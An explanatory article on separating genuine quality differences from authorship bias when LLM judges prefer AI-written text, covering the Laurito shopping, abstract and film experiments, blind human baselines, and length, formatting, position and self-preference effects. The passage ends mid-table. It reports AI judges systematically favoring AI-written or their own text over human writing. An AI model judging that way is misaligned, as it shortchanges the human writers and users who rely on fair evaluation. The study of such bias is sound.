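# Telling quality from authorship bias when AI models prefer AI-written text

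## Why a preference for AI text has more than one explanation

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rank search results, grade essays and help train other models by judging which of two answers is better. When an LLM compares an AI-written text with a human-written one, it often chooses the AI-written one. The AI text may be better, because it is clearer or more complete. The model may also favor text because a machine wrote it, or because it is in the style machines use. Either explanation could produce the same choices, so counting how often the model chooses AI text isn't enough to tell them apart.

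*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty with a shopping experiment. Several LLMs wrote descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, working from a list of each product's features. LLMs then chose which of two items to recommend, where both were the same product but one had the human description and the other had the AI description. The prompt, printed in the 2024 preprint *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues), requires a choice even if the products are "more or less functionally identical". When GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written the AI description, the LLMs recommended that version 89% of the time. People who read the pairs without knowing who wrote them recommended it 36% of the time.

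That gap may well reflect bias, but the 89% figure alone could not have shown it. If human readers had also chosen GPT-4's version 89% of the time, the figure would simply mean that GPT-4 writes good advertisements.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score a text or choose the better of two, where one could have asked a human instead (*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, 2026). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) popularized the practice and found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

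In a pairwise comparison, an LLM judge is given a task and two texts, A and B, and answers with the letter of the one it picks. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece, so a researcher who can see these probabilities can take the ones for "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. Otherwise, the researcher records only the letter. The preference rate for a source is the share of comparisons, over many pairs, in which the judge picks that source's text.

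In scoring, the judge reads one text at a time, often alongside a rubric, and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that scores can show that two texts are both bad, while a comparison can only rank one above the other. However, judges differ in severity, so a 7 from one may be a 5 from another.

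In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM scored the same human and AI stories on eleven dimensions of creativity, with no indication of who wrote them. The LLM's scores favored the AI stories and differed sharply from the human ratings. On some dimensions, it gave every AI story the same score, even though the stories came from different models.

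### What can move the choice

AI models may prefer AI-written text because it is better, which would not be bias. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human raters tended to prefer LLM-improved versions of scientific passages to the originals, most of all for clarity. But a substantial portion of the originals won, and raters split over which version seemed more trustworthy or authentic. LLM judges also respond to quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges a complete answer and a mechanically truncated copy, and they chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

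Length is harder to classify because it is a confound, a property that varies with authorship and can sway the judge by itself. When Laurito and colleagues had LLMs write abstracts for scientific papers, the results were two to three times as long as the human abstracts until the researchers added a word limit to the prompt. Without the limit, a judge that preferred longer texts regardless of authorship would have appeared to prefer AI text.

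Answer length can strongly sway a judge. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews earlier work on chatbots trained on human ratings, in which a reward based only on answer length reproduced most of the apparent improvement from training. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge, correcting for length raised agreement with human votes on the public site Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

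But longer texts also tend to contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes most of the advantage of long answers to their extra information, and also a finding that GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and information by using pairs of texts with equal content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the version with elaborate, authoritative-sounding but empty clauses in every pair, while obvious filler counted against a text.

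Judges also differ in how length affects their verdicts. Soumik expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length in a way designed not to improve them, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, favored the longer answers (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, favored the shorter ones (−0.12). A length correction that suits one judge will therefore distort another's results. Correcting for length can also hide real differences in quality. On SummEval, a collection of machine summaries with human quality scores, people gave longer summaries better scores, and when Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, they recovered fewer of the best summaries.

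Formatting is a less doubtful explanation. Soumik presented identical content once as plain prose and once with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The human baseline is small, but the other four judges differ from it widely. LLMs readily produce markdown, so when their text is compared with human prose, a preference for markdown would look like a preference for AI text.

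A judge may also favor text that is familiar to it. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model, and it is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the words. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared LLM verdicts with human votes on the same pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Most of the models they could test leaned toward the lower-perplexity answer, and several did so more strongly than people. When perplexity was equal, whether an answer was the judge's own made little difference for most judges. GPT-4, which had shown the strongest preference for its own answers, was missing from this test because its perplexities were not available.

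The last influence is the judge's belief about who wrote a text, which can affect a preference even when the texts are identical. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), three current LLMs scored the same texts under different author labels, and the scores changed with the labels, though not always in the same direction. Claude scored a text on chess 0.77 higher when it carried a rival model's name, while Gemini scored another text 0.28 lower. Researchers call a change in judgment a label effect when only the stated author differs. The judges in the shopping experiment saw no labels, though they may have guessed who wrote the texts.

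### Pro-AI preference and self-preference

A pro-AI preference is a judge's tendency to choose AI-written text over human-written text, whichever AI wrote it, while a self-preference is its tendency to choose its own text over any other author's. A judge could pick AI text over human text 80% of the time and still pick its own answers over a competing model's only 50% of the time. The literature conflates the two. The creativity study, for example, labels its result "self-preference bias", although the favored stories came from several models.

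Many studies test only whether a judge prefers its own answers to another model's, with no human-written text in the comparison. Neither a positive nor a null result in such a study shows whether the judge is biased against human writers. Likewise, a judge that prefers its own résumés to human ones is not necessarily favoring itself, since it might have preferred any model's résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) therefore reports comparisons with human writers and with other LLMs separately.

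The shopping data allow a direct test of self-preference, because the same five models served as writers and judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) arranges the preference rates from that experiment, and from its companions on paper abstracts and film summaries, in grids with one row per writer and one column per judge. After adjusting for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general liking for AI text, self-preference would appear as an excess on the diagonal, where models judge their own writing. The excess averaged 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true excess of 5 points. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, at rates between 77% and 95%.

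So these models had a strong pro-AI preference and no detectable self-preference. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and the result doesn't rule out a self-preference of less than about 3 points. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found a similar pattern for summaries: judges preferred machine summaries to human ones even when the machine summaries came from a different model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

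Żatuchin also ran the test on a grid from an earlier study by Tan and colleagues and found an excess of 15 points. In that study, models answered a question after reading two passages, one they had generated and one retrieved from a document collection. A model's own passage repeats claims the model would already make, so this setup can't distinguish agreement with the passage's content from a preference for its prose.

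### One rate, two unknowns

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write down the problem in a form that most of the research designs share, at least implicitly:

P(choose A) = σ(quality gap + bias)

The quality gap is how much better text A is than text B, regardless of who wrote them. The bias is whatever else pushes the judge toward A. The probability P that the judge prefers A is σ(quality gap + bias), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%. Its inverse is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), so taking the log-odds of a preference rate gives the sum of the quality gap and the bias.

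Suppose a judge picks the AI text 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, or log-odds of 1.10. If an unbiased judge would pick the AI text 60% of the time, quality accounts for 0.41 of the log-odds. Bias accounts for the other 0.69, doubling the odds from 1.5 to 3. If an unbiased judge would also pick the AI text 75% of the time, the bias is zero. The observed rate is the same in both cases.

| Rate of an unbiased judge | Quality gap | Implied bias at an observed 75% | Effect of the bias on the odds |
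|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 | × 3 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.69 | × 2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0 | none |
| 85% | 1.73 | −0.64 | × 0.53 |

The last row describes a judge that prefers AI text but is biased against it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, slightly preferred its own answers to a competitor's, choosing them 52.3% of the time. A panel of three other models chose them more often, 54.5% of the time.

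The arithmetic in the table treats all pairs as alike, but the quality gap varies from pair to pair. Suppose a judge has a bias of 0.69, and the AI text is much better in half the pairs (gap +3) and much worse in the other half (gap −3). An unbiased judge would pick the AI text in 50% of these pairs. The biased judge picks it in 98% of the first group and 9% of the second, or about 53% overall. Working backward from that average gives a bias of only 0.13, even though the judge's bias is still 0.69. The estimate is too low because the bias rarely changes the choice when one text is much better, so it shows mainly in pairs where the two texts are close in quality.

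Xu and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons does not separate quality from bias. Suppose every text has its own unknown quality, and one bias coefficient applies to a fixed feature of the text, such as elaborate wording. Raising the quality of every text that has the feature and lowering the coefficient by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no set of choices can favor one version over the other. Xu and colleagues checked this result on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. None of the sets carried any information about the coefficient, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. Authorship is a feature of this kind whenever each text has one author. Statistical software will still print an estimate, but the estimate comes from the modeling assumptions, typically that the feature is unrelated to true quality.

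Katoch and colleagues fitted a statistical model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, with added terms for position, length and a judge's affinity to its own model family. The affinity term was 0.41, which multiplies the odds of a verdict in favor of the judge's family by 1.5. But if GPT-4 is the only judge, each competitor either always or never belongs to the judge's family, so the same verdicts would also fit if OpenAI's models were simply better by that amount. The 0.41 has no confidence interval and probably depends heavily on the fitting method.

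### Position effects and order swapping

A position effect, a judge's tendency to pick a text because it comes first or second in the prompt, is one distortion that can be measured from the choices alone. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models judged 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts disagreed 25% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B. Scoring texts one at a time does not fully avoid the problem, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in a rubric also shifts the result.

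Whether newer models still show position effects depends on how they are tested. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and found almost no lean toward either position, at most 0.04. Xu and colleagues made judges choose between different answers and estimated a position term of +1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which means it would choose the first of two equally good texts about 80% of the time. DeepSeek-chat, at −2.40, would choose the second about 92% of the time. The results likely differ because Soumik's judges could declare a tie, which is easy when the answers are identical, while Xu and colleagues' judges had to pick one even when the answers were close. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also notes that position effects are strongest when the quality gap is small.

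The standard remedy is order swapping, in which every pair is shown twice, once in each order. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves why this works. The log-odds of choosing the AI text are the preference plus the position term when it comes first, and the preference minus the position term when it comes second. Half the sum of the two log-odds is the preference, and half the difference is the position term. A single order gives only one equation, so it can't separate the two terms.

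Most studies average the choices, which is cruder than averaging the log-odds and can hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time, whatever it says, and in the remaining 20% picks the AI text nine times out of ten. Because each pair appears in both orders, the position-based choices land on the AI text half the time. The observed rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, although the judge picks the AI text 90% of the time when its choice depends on the texts. Swapping the order keeps the position-based choices from favoring either author, but it also pulls the observed rate toward 50%.

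Żatuchin found that position bias explained why Llama 3.1 70B seemed biased against its own writing in the shopping data. The model chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, well below its rate for other models' descriptions. But the order of the two descriptions decided its choice in 72% of the pairs that included its own descriptions, compared with 26% of the other pairs. Among the pairs in which it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own descriptions 83% of the time, in line with its rate for other models' descriptions.

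Swapping the order of the answers doesn't change the other two terms. A judge that favors elaborate answers will favor them in either position, and Xu and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over both orders did not improve the accuracy of rankings that elaborate wording had distorted.

### Pinning down the terms

A judge's choices alone can't separate quality from bias, so researchers need other evidence. They can estimate the quality gap using human readers who aren't told who wrote each text, or using a gold judgment from checkable answers or panels of other models. They can select pairs of texts of equal quality, so that the quality gap is near zero and the remaining preference is bias. Rewriting a text in different words while keeping its content shows how much of a preference depends on style. Putting a false author label on an unchanged text shows how much the verdict depends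 on belief about the author. Researchers can also train a model to recognize its own writing better or worse, to test whether recognition causes its bias toward itself.

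## Blind human readers as the baseline

Laurito and colleagues compared the models' choices in their product, paper and film experiments with those of blind human readers. They attribute bias to LLMs only where LLMs choose the AI version more often than those readers do, and they measure the bias as the difference between the two rates.

The rule depends on the human rate being a plausible upper limit on how much of the preference quality can explain. If AI prose were a valid sign that a product was better, people reading the descriptions should respond to it too. Any preference beyond the human rate would then come from something particular to the models.

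### How the experiments worked

Laurito and colleagues borrowed their design from studies of hiring discrimination. In one, researchers sent Swedish employers identical job applications, some under Swedish-sounding names and some under Arab-sounding ones. Since only the name differed, any difference in the replies had to come from the name. The LLM experiments vary the prose instead of the name. But changing the prose may also change the information it gives the reader, and the three experiments differ in how well they prevent this.

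The product experiment controls content best. GPT-4 read each seller's description and extracted a list of features, leaving out promotional language. The models then wrote new descriptions from only the product's title and that list. They could omit facts the seller had mentioned, but could add only what they already knew or made up. The descriptions still tended to overstate the products' merits, so for the 2024 preprint Laurito and colleagues tried a second prompt that left out the title and no longer asked for an attractive text. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions over the sellers' 88% of the time with the original prompt and 87% with the second, so a request for sales talk doesn't explain its preference.

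Human and AI versions can more easily differ in content when the text is a scientific abstract. The models received the full text of 100 papers without their abstracts and wrote new abstracts of roughly the original length. The judge then chose which of two papers to include in a literature review. A model could mention a result that the human authors left out, and the judge would be right to count that in the new abstract's favor.

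The film experiment has the weakest control. The human plot summaries came from Wikipedia, while the models received only the title and year of each of 250 films and had to recall the plot. An AI summary could describe different events from the human one or get the plot wrong. Laurito and colleagues treat the paired texts as equivalent in content, but the film procedure did not ensure this. They describe a length limit only for the abstracts.

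Laurito and colleagues gave the LLM judges every pair in both orders. The judges answered in free text, and a second query extracted the choice. The researchers dropped answers with no clear choice. In one set of 220 product comparisons, GPT-3.5 gave 44 such answers.

For the human baseline, they recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, six for each dataset. The assistants chose between the human version and a version by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, without knowing which was which, and could also say that they had no preference. The published paper reports these rates of choosing the AI version:

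| Texts | AI writer | People | LLMs | Difference | LLM odds ÷ human odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points | 14 |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points | 4.8 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points | 2.3 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points | 1.6 |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points | 1.7 |
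| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point | 0.96 |

The last column applies the formula from the previous section, using the human rate in place of an unbiased judge's. By the rule, the LLMs are biased in five of the six rows, and the bias is much larger for products than for anything else.

### Why products and papers got different verdicts

In the preprint, GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions 88% of the time, while people chose them 28% of the time. For paper abstracts, the rates were 77% and 60%. Laurito and colleagues concluded that the models discriminated in the product test but called the paper result inconclusive, although the models chose AI-written text more often than people did in both tests.

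For products, models preferred the AI descriptions, but people mostly chose the sellers' versions, so the AI style didn't seem to show any quality that human readers could recognize. Laurito and colleagues acknowledged that LLMs might be "superhuman" shoppers that notice things people miss, but they thought bias was more likely. For papers, people also leaned toward the AI abstracts, so GPT-4 may write better abstracts than scientists do. An abstract's style is also a sample of the paper's style, so it may be reasonable to infer something about the paper from it.

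The published version makes a bolder claim, that the experiments and the human test together are strong evidence of bias, though it also calls the human test preliminary. The preprint's caution about papers still seems right, because a gap of that size can arise without any bias.

Two judges may agree about which text is better and still differ in how reliably they pick it. The log-odds that a judge chooses the AI text can be written as k × quality gap + bias, where k is larger for a more consistent judge. Suppose neither people nor the model has any bias, but the model's k is twice as large. If people choose the AI text 60% of the time, their log-odds are 0.41, so the model's are 0.81 and it chooses the AI text 69% of the time. Subtracting the human rate from the model's would then give a bias of nine points where none exists. To explain the published rates for GPT-4's abstracts without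 bias, 61% for people and 78% for models, the models would have to be 2.8 times as consistent as the people. For GPT-4's film summaries, the factor is 2.6. Research assistants who skim abstracts from unfamiliar fields might well be that inconsistent.

Greater consistency alone does not explain why the LLMs chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time. People chose them 36% of the time, and a more consistent judge with the same view of quality would choose them even less often, because greater consistency moves the rate further from 50%. This argument assumes the pairs are alike. It could fail if the AI descriptions were slightly better in most pairs and much worse in a few, but nothing in the study points to such a mix.

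The rule also gives odd results for weak judges. In the preprint, Qwen1.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53% of the time and its paper abstracts 52%. Compared with people, it looks biased toward AI by 25 points on products and against AI by 8 points on papers. But both of its rates were close to chance, and in the product experiment it picked the first description 68% of the time. A judge that chose at random would look biased toward AI wherever people prefer human text. An excess over the human rate is therefore much better evidence of bias when the judge's own rate is also well above 50%, as it was for most of the larger models on products.

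Even if models prefer AI text much more often than human readers do, the difference doesn't show what the models are responding to. Laurito and colleagues note that human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, ethnicity or nationality, while LLM prose mostly lacks them. A model with familiar social prejudices might mark down some human texts because of these signs and so appear to favor AI text. Comparing the model with human readers can't distinguish this from a preference for AI prose.

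### Stories by newer models

The models in these experiments are old. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compares how people and an LLM judge score more recent writing. Laurito and colleagues compared choices instead of scores.

The 100 human-written stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to short premises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other premises in the same collection. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, one at a time, so that a high score for fluency, for example, would not affect the score for originality. The 115 human readers, who ranged from professors to laypeople, used the same definitions and scale.

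People found the two sets hard to tell apart in quality. Their scores differed significantly on only two of the eleven dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and both favored the AI stories. The judge favored the AI stories significantly on all eleven. Five of the dimensions show how the averages compare:

| Dimension | People, human stories | People, AI stories | LLM, human stories | LLM, AI stories |
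|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge's novelty scores for AI and human stories differed by 0.70 points, compared with 0.15 for people's scores. On surprise, people slightly preferred the human stories, while the judge preferred the AI ones.

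The table also shows why the counts of significant results, two for people and eleven for the judge, exaggerate the contrast. For elaboration, the gap between AI and human stories was larger in people's ratings (0.37) than in the judge's (0.14), and for overall creativity the two gaps were about equal. The judge's differences were significant partly because its scores hardly varied. It gave every AI story and nearly every human story a 5 for creativity, which left almost no room for a larger gap. People gave the AI stories the higher average on ten of the eleven dimensions, but with only about two ratings per story, most of those differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The judge's gap was still larger than people's on nine dimensions, which supports a real excess over the human baseline, though its size is hard to estimate.

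The judge's scores also differed from people's on human-written stories. The study compared the two using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the stories in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the human-written stories, the correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores most closely, while people's followed qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. People also rated the AI stories as more elaborate. So at least part of the judge's preference could come from treating detail as creativity, which would favor AI stories regardless of whom the judge attributed them to.

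Several features of the design limit the result. There was only one judge, and it was already well behind the models whose stories it scored. The human and AI stories answered different premises, so the study compared two collections rather than matched pairs. Most readers (91%) were native Italian speakers, and the site offered each story in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read one in Italian was reading an AI's wording. This may have made the two sets seem more alike to readers than they were in the original English.

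### Few readers, ties and low agreement

The human rate is often a rough estimate. The preprint reports 279 human choices about GPT-4's abstracts. If these were independent, the margin of error around the 60% rate would be about 6 points either way, but it is probably wider because a handful of people made all the choices, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If six people judged equal numbers of pairs, and one of them switched from choosing the AI abstract half the time to choosing it every time, the human rate would rise by 8 points, about half the gap between people and GPT-4. The human rate for GPT-4's product descriptions also rose by 8 points between the two versions of the study, from 28% in the preprint to 36% in print. A change of that size hardly matters for products, where the gap is more than 50 points, but it could matter a lot for abstracts and films.

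Counting ties also widened the gap in the preprint. The assistants could say that they had no preference, while the models had to choose, and Laurito and colleagues left the human ties in the denominator. For GPT-4's abstracts, people chose the AI version 167 times and the human version 88 times, with 24 ties. The human rate is 60% with ties and 65% without them, so leaving them out shrinks the gap with GPT-4's 77% from 17 points to about 12. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, people chose the AI version more often than the human version, 114 times to 100, but the 35 ties lowered the reported rate to 46%. Offering the models a "no preference" option, or dropping ties on both sides, would make the two rates comparable.

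Averages can also hide disagreement about what makes a text good. Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) analyzes 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four LLMs, including GPT-4o. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature had scored the essays on a 100-point rubric. The LLM essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44. Two criteria, spelling norms and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 44.7% of that gap. Every rater gave every LLM essay the maximum score for spelling.

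The students had the highest average, or tied for it, on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing, which were also among the criteria on which the raters agreed least. Park and Han measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same scores and close to 0 when their scores have little in common. For a single rater, it was 0.61 on the total but below 0.2 on each of these three criteria. The total, which favors the LLMs, therefore looks fairly reliable, but it is most reliable about spelling and register. The rubric gives half of its points to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework on which the raters drew. The LLMs still scored higher when Park and Han changed the weights.

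The Korean study has no LLM judge, so it can't show whether one would favor LLM essays more than human raters do. Its raters were also only partly blind, because they had learned who wrote an earlier batch of essays before helping to draft the rubric, and they noted a guess about each essay's author while scoring it. The study still shows how much a human verdict depends on the criteria. An LLM judge that strongly favored the LLM essays would look well calibrated when compared with these raters' total scores but might look biased when compared with their creativity scores, which are too noisy to show by how much.

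### Which readers count

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) show in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that the choice of readers can reverse the baseline. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all current students or graduates of leading creative writing programs, to write excerpts of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three LLMs did the same task. The 28 writers, as expert judges, and 131 lay readers from the online platform Prolific then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing the source.

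When the LLMs worked from a prompt with instructions and examples, the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned the models by training them further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of cases. The lay readers preferred the AI writing in both conditions.

Suppose an LLM judge chooses the AI excerpt 60% of the time in both conditions. The experts chose the prompted AI excerpts at most 17.3% of the time, so the judge's odds of choosing them are at least seven times the experts' odds. By the rule of Laurito and colleagues, that is a severe bias. With the fine-tuned excerpts, the same judge matches the experts almost exactly. Compared with lay readers, it may show no bias in either condition.

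Lay readers explained their choices by flow, organization and clarity, and often said that an excerpt was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax. Both groups can be right, since an excerpt can be easy to follow and still have a dull voice. The right baseline depends on what the LLM judge is for. A model that recommends holiday reading should probably resemble the lay readers, and one that screens submissions to a literary magazine should resemble the experts. For the shopping experiment, the natural baseline would be people who might buy the product, but Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their research assistants were not actual users.

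General readers also favored AI fiction in a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. In the preprint, *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults each read one story, by a person or by ChatGPT, and the AI stories got higher ratings for quality and absorption. In the published version, with 1,682 participants, the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). An LLM judge that mildly preferred ChatGPT's stories would match these readers' preference.

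This was not a blind evaluation, however. The researchers told half of the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. These labels affected the ratings, but averaging over them should remove most of their influence on the comparison between human and AI stories. Still, every participant had been told whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the story, and people who are thinking about AI may read differently from people who are thinking only about the story.

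Even without a label, readers form their own beliefs about the author. In two further experiments in *Bot or not*, 905 adults read one human-written and one AI-written story and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Accuracy was about 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. A rate as low as 40% suggests that readers were using a misleading cue. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025) identifies readability as one such cue. Its participants tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, yet they found the human text more readable than the AI text in only about 30% of pairs.

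Blind readers who prefer human authorship on principle might reward whatever they take to be human, which would affect the baseline. If they take smooth prose as a sign of a human author, they would choose the AI text more often. Readers who can spot AI writing might choose it less often. In the Villanova study, readers with more experience of AI systems guessed authorship more accurately, but readers more familiar with fiction did not. Asking blind readers to guess the author after they have chosen would let researchers check whether guesses and choices are related, without prompting readers to think about authorship while they choose.

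### The baseline changes with the task

People sometimes favor AI text by a wide margin. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publishes plain-language summaries for the public. In the blinded trial *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (2025), Cochrane editorial staff and laypeople assessed summaries by ChatGPT-4o and by human researchers. They found the AI summaries acceptable in two-thirds of assessments and the human ones in a third. They guessed the author correctly only a third of the time, so they can't have been favoring texts they had correctly recognized as AI. An LLM judge would have to prefer these AI summaries at a very high rate before anyone could call it biased.

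In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news* (2026), 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI-generated news higher than human-written news on four of seven indicators. The largest difference was 0.60 points, for headline relevance, while the difference for readability was only 0.12. The students saw no significant difference in factual accuracy or use of sources.

The rate at which people prefer AI text therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of text. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, and a researcher who used that rate as the baseline for abstracts would find far more bias than the evidence on abstracts supports.

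The AI models writing the text also change, and *Confidence without consensus?* (2026) offers a more current version of the abstract experiment. For each of 15 published urology studies, it pairs the human abstract with abstracts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight urologists read all 60 abstracts without identifying information, rated their quality and credibility, and guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each one. They recognized the AI abstracts 49.3% of the time and the human ones 62.4% of the time. Specialists are better placed than general research assistants to notice when an abstract leaves out an important result. Giving the same 60 abstracts to LLM judges would test the preference for AI abstracts with recent models as writers and more suitable readers as the human baseline.

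### When human readers miss something

Even a large panel of well-chosen readers measures human preference, which can differ from quality in either direction. In the formula, the model's log-odds minus the human log-odds equals the model's bias minus the human bias, provided both respond equally to quality. If people are also biased toward AI prose, the two biases partly cancel and the model appears less biased than it is. Laurito and colleagues use the human comparison partly to separate a bias particular to LLMs from what they call "AI charisma", an appeal that works on people too. This is sensible, but a model and its human readers could both favor fluent, confident prose over better writing, and the comparison would not reveal it. People chose GPT-3.5's film summaries 57% of the time and the LLMs chose them 56% of the time, but these similar rates don't show whether either group chose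 on merit.

The rule can also make the opposite error. A model might prefer an AI abstract because it states the main result precisely, while a hurried human assistant prefers the human one because it reads more naturally. The model would then exceed the human rate and be wrongly classed as biased. This "superhuman shopper" objection is weaker for products, since the AI descriptions were written from a list of facts in the human ones and so had little extra information for a careful reader to find. It is a serious possibility for abstracts, where the AI writer saw the full paper.

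Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After their blind comparisons, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their expert writers and told them they had preferred some AI excerpts. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognize good writing, and some questioned their criteria. If experts revise their standards after learning the result, it is hard to say whether their earlier choices or their later doubts are the better guide to quality.

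For style, matching the readers the judge is supposed to serve may be the best available standard, since there may be no higher authority. Factual accuracy needs a separate check. The journalism students' accuracy ratings measure how accurate an article seemed, and an article can seem accurate and be wrong. If a model and a panel of readers disagree about which of two answers is correct, someone has to check the answers, because asking more readers mainly gives a more precise measure of what readers believe.

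## Outside measures of quality: checkable answers and panels of other models

Some tasks have answers that can be checked, such as math problems with known solutions and computer programs that can be tested. For these, researchers can compare an LLM judge's choice with the facts. Where no such check exists, they have combined the verdicts of several other models and treated the result as the truth. Both methods come from research on self-preference, and nearly all the texts in these experiments are by AI models, so the results bear only indirectly on whether models prefer AI-written text to human-written text.

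### Tasks with a right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave 11 LLM judges 500 math problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and the programming exercises of MBPP+, which come with tests. The judges were open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge first answered the tasks, then compared its answers with those of seven other models, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The seven models were the same for every judge, so the results can be compared across judges.

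The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. If one order produced a winner and the other a tie, the researchers kept the winner. If the two orders produced opposite winners, they recorded a tie. Each judge had to answer with a single letter, so it could not work through the problem before choosing.

Qwen2.5-72B chose its own math answers in 55% of all comparisons, from 86% against Mistral-7B down to 16% against GPT-4o. A fair judge that was good at math might do the same. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two rates:

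- The legitimate self-preference ratio takes the pairs in which the judge chose its own answer, and gives the share in which that answer was correct.
- The harmful self-preference propensity takes the pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, and gives the share in which the judge chose its own answer anyway.

Suppose there are 100 such pairs for one judge and one rival:

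| | Judge chose its own answer | Judge chose the rival's answer or a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's answer was right | 93 | 2 | 95 |
| Rival's answer was right | 4 | 1 | 5 |

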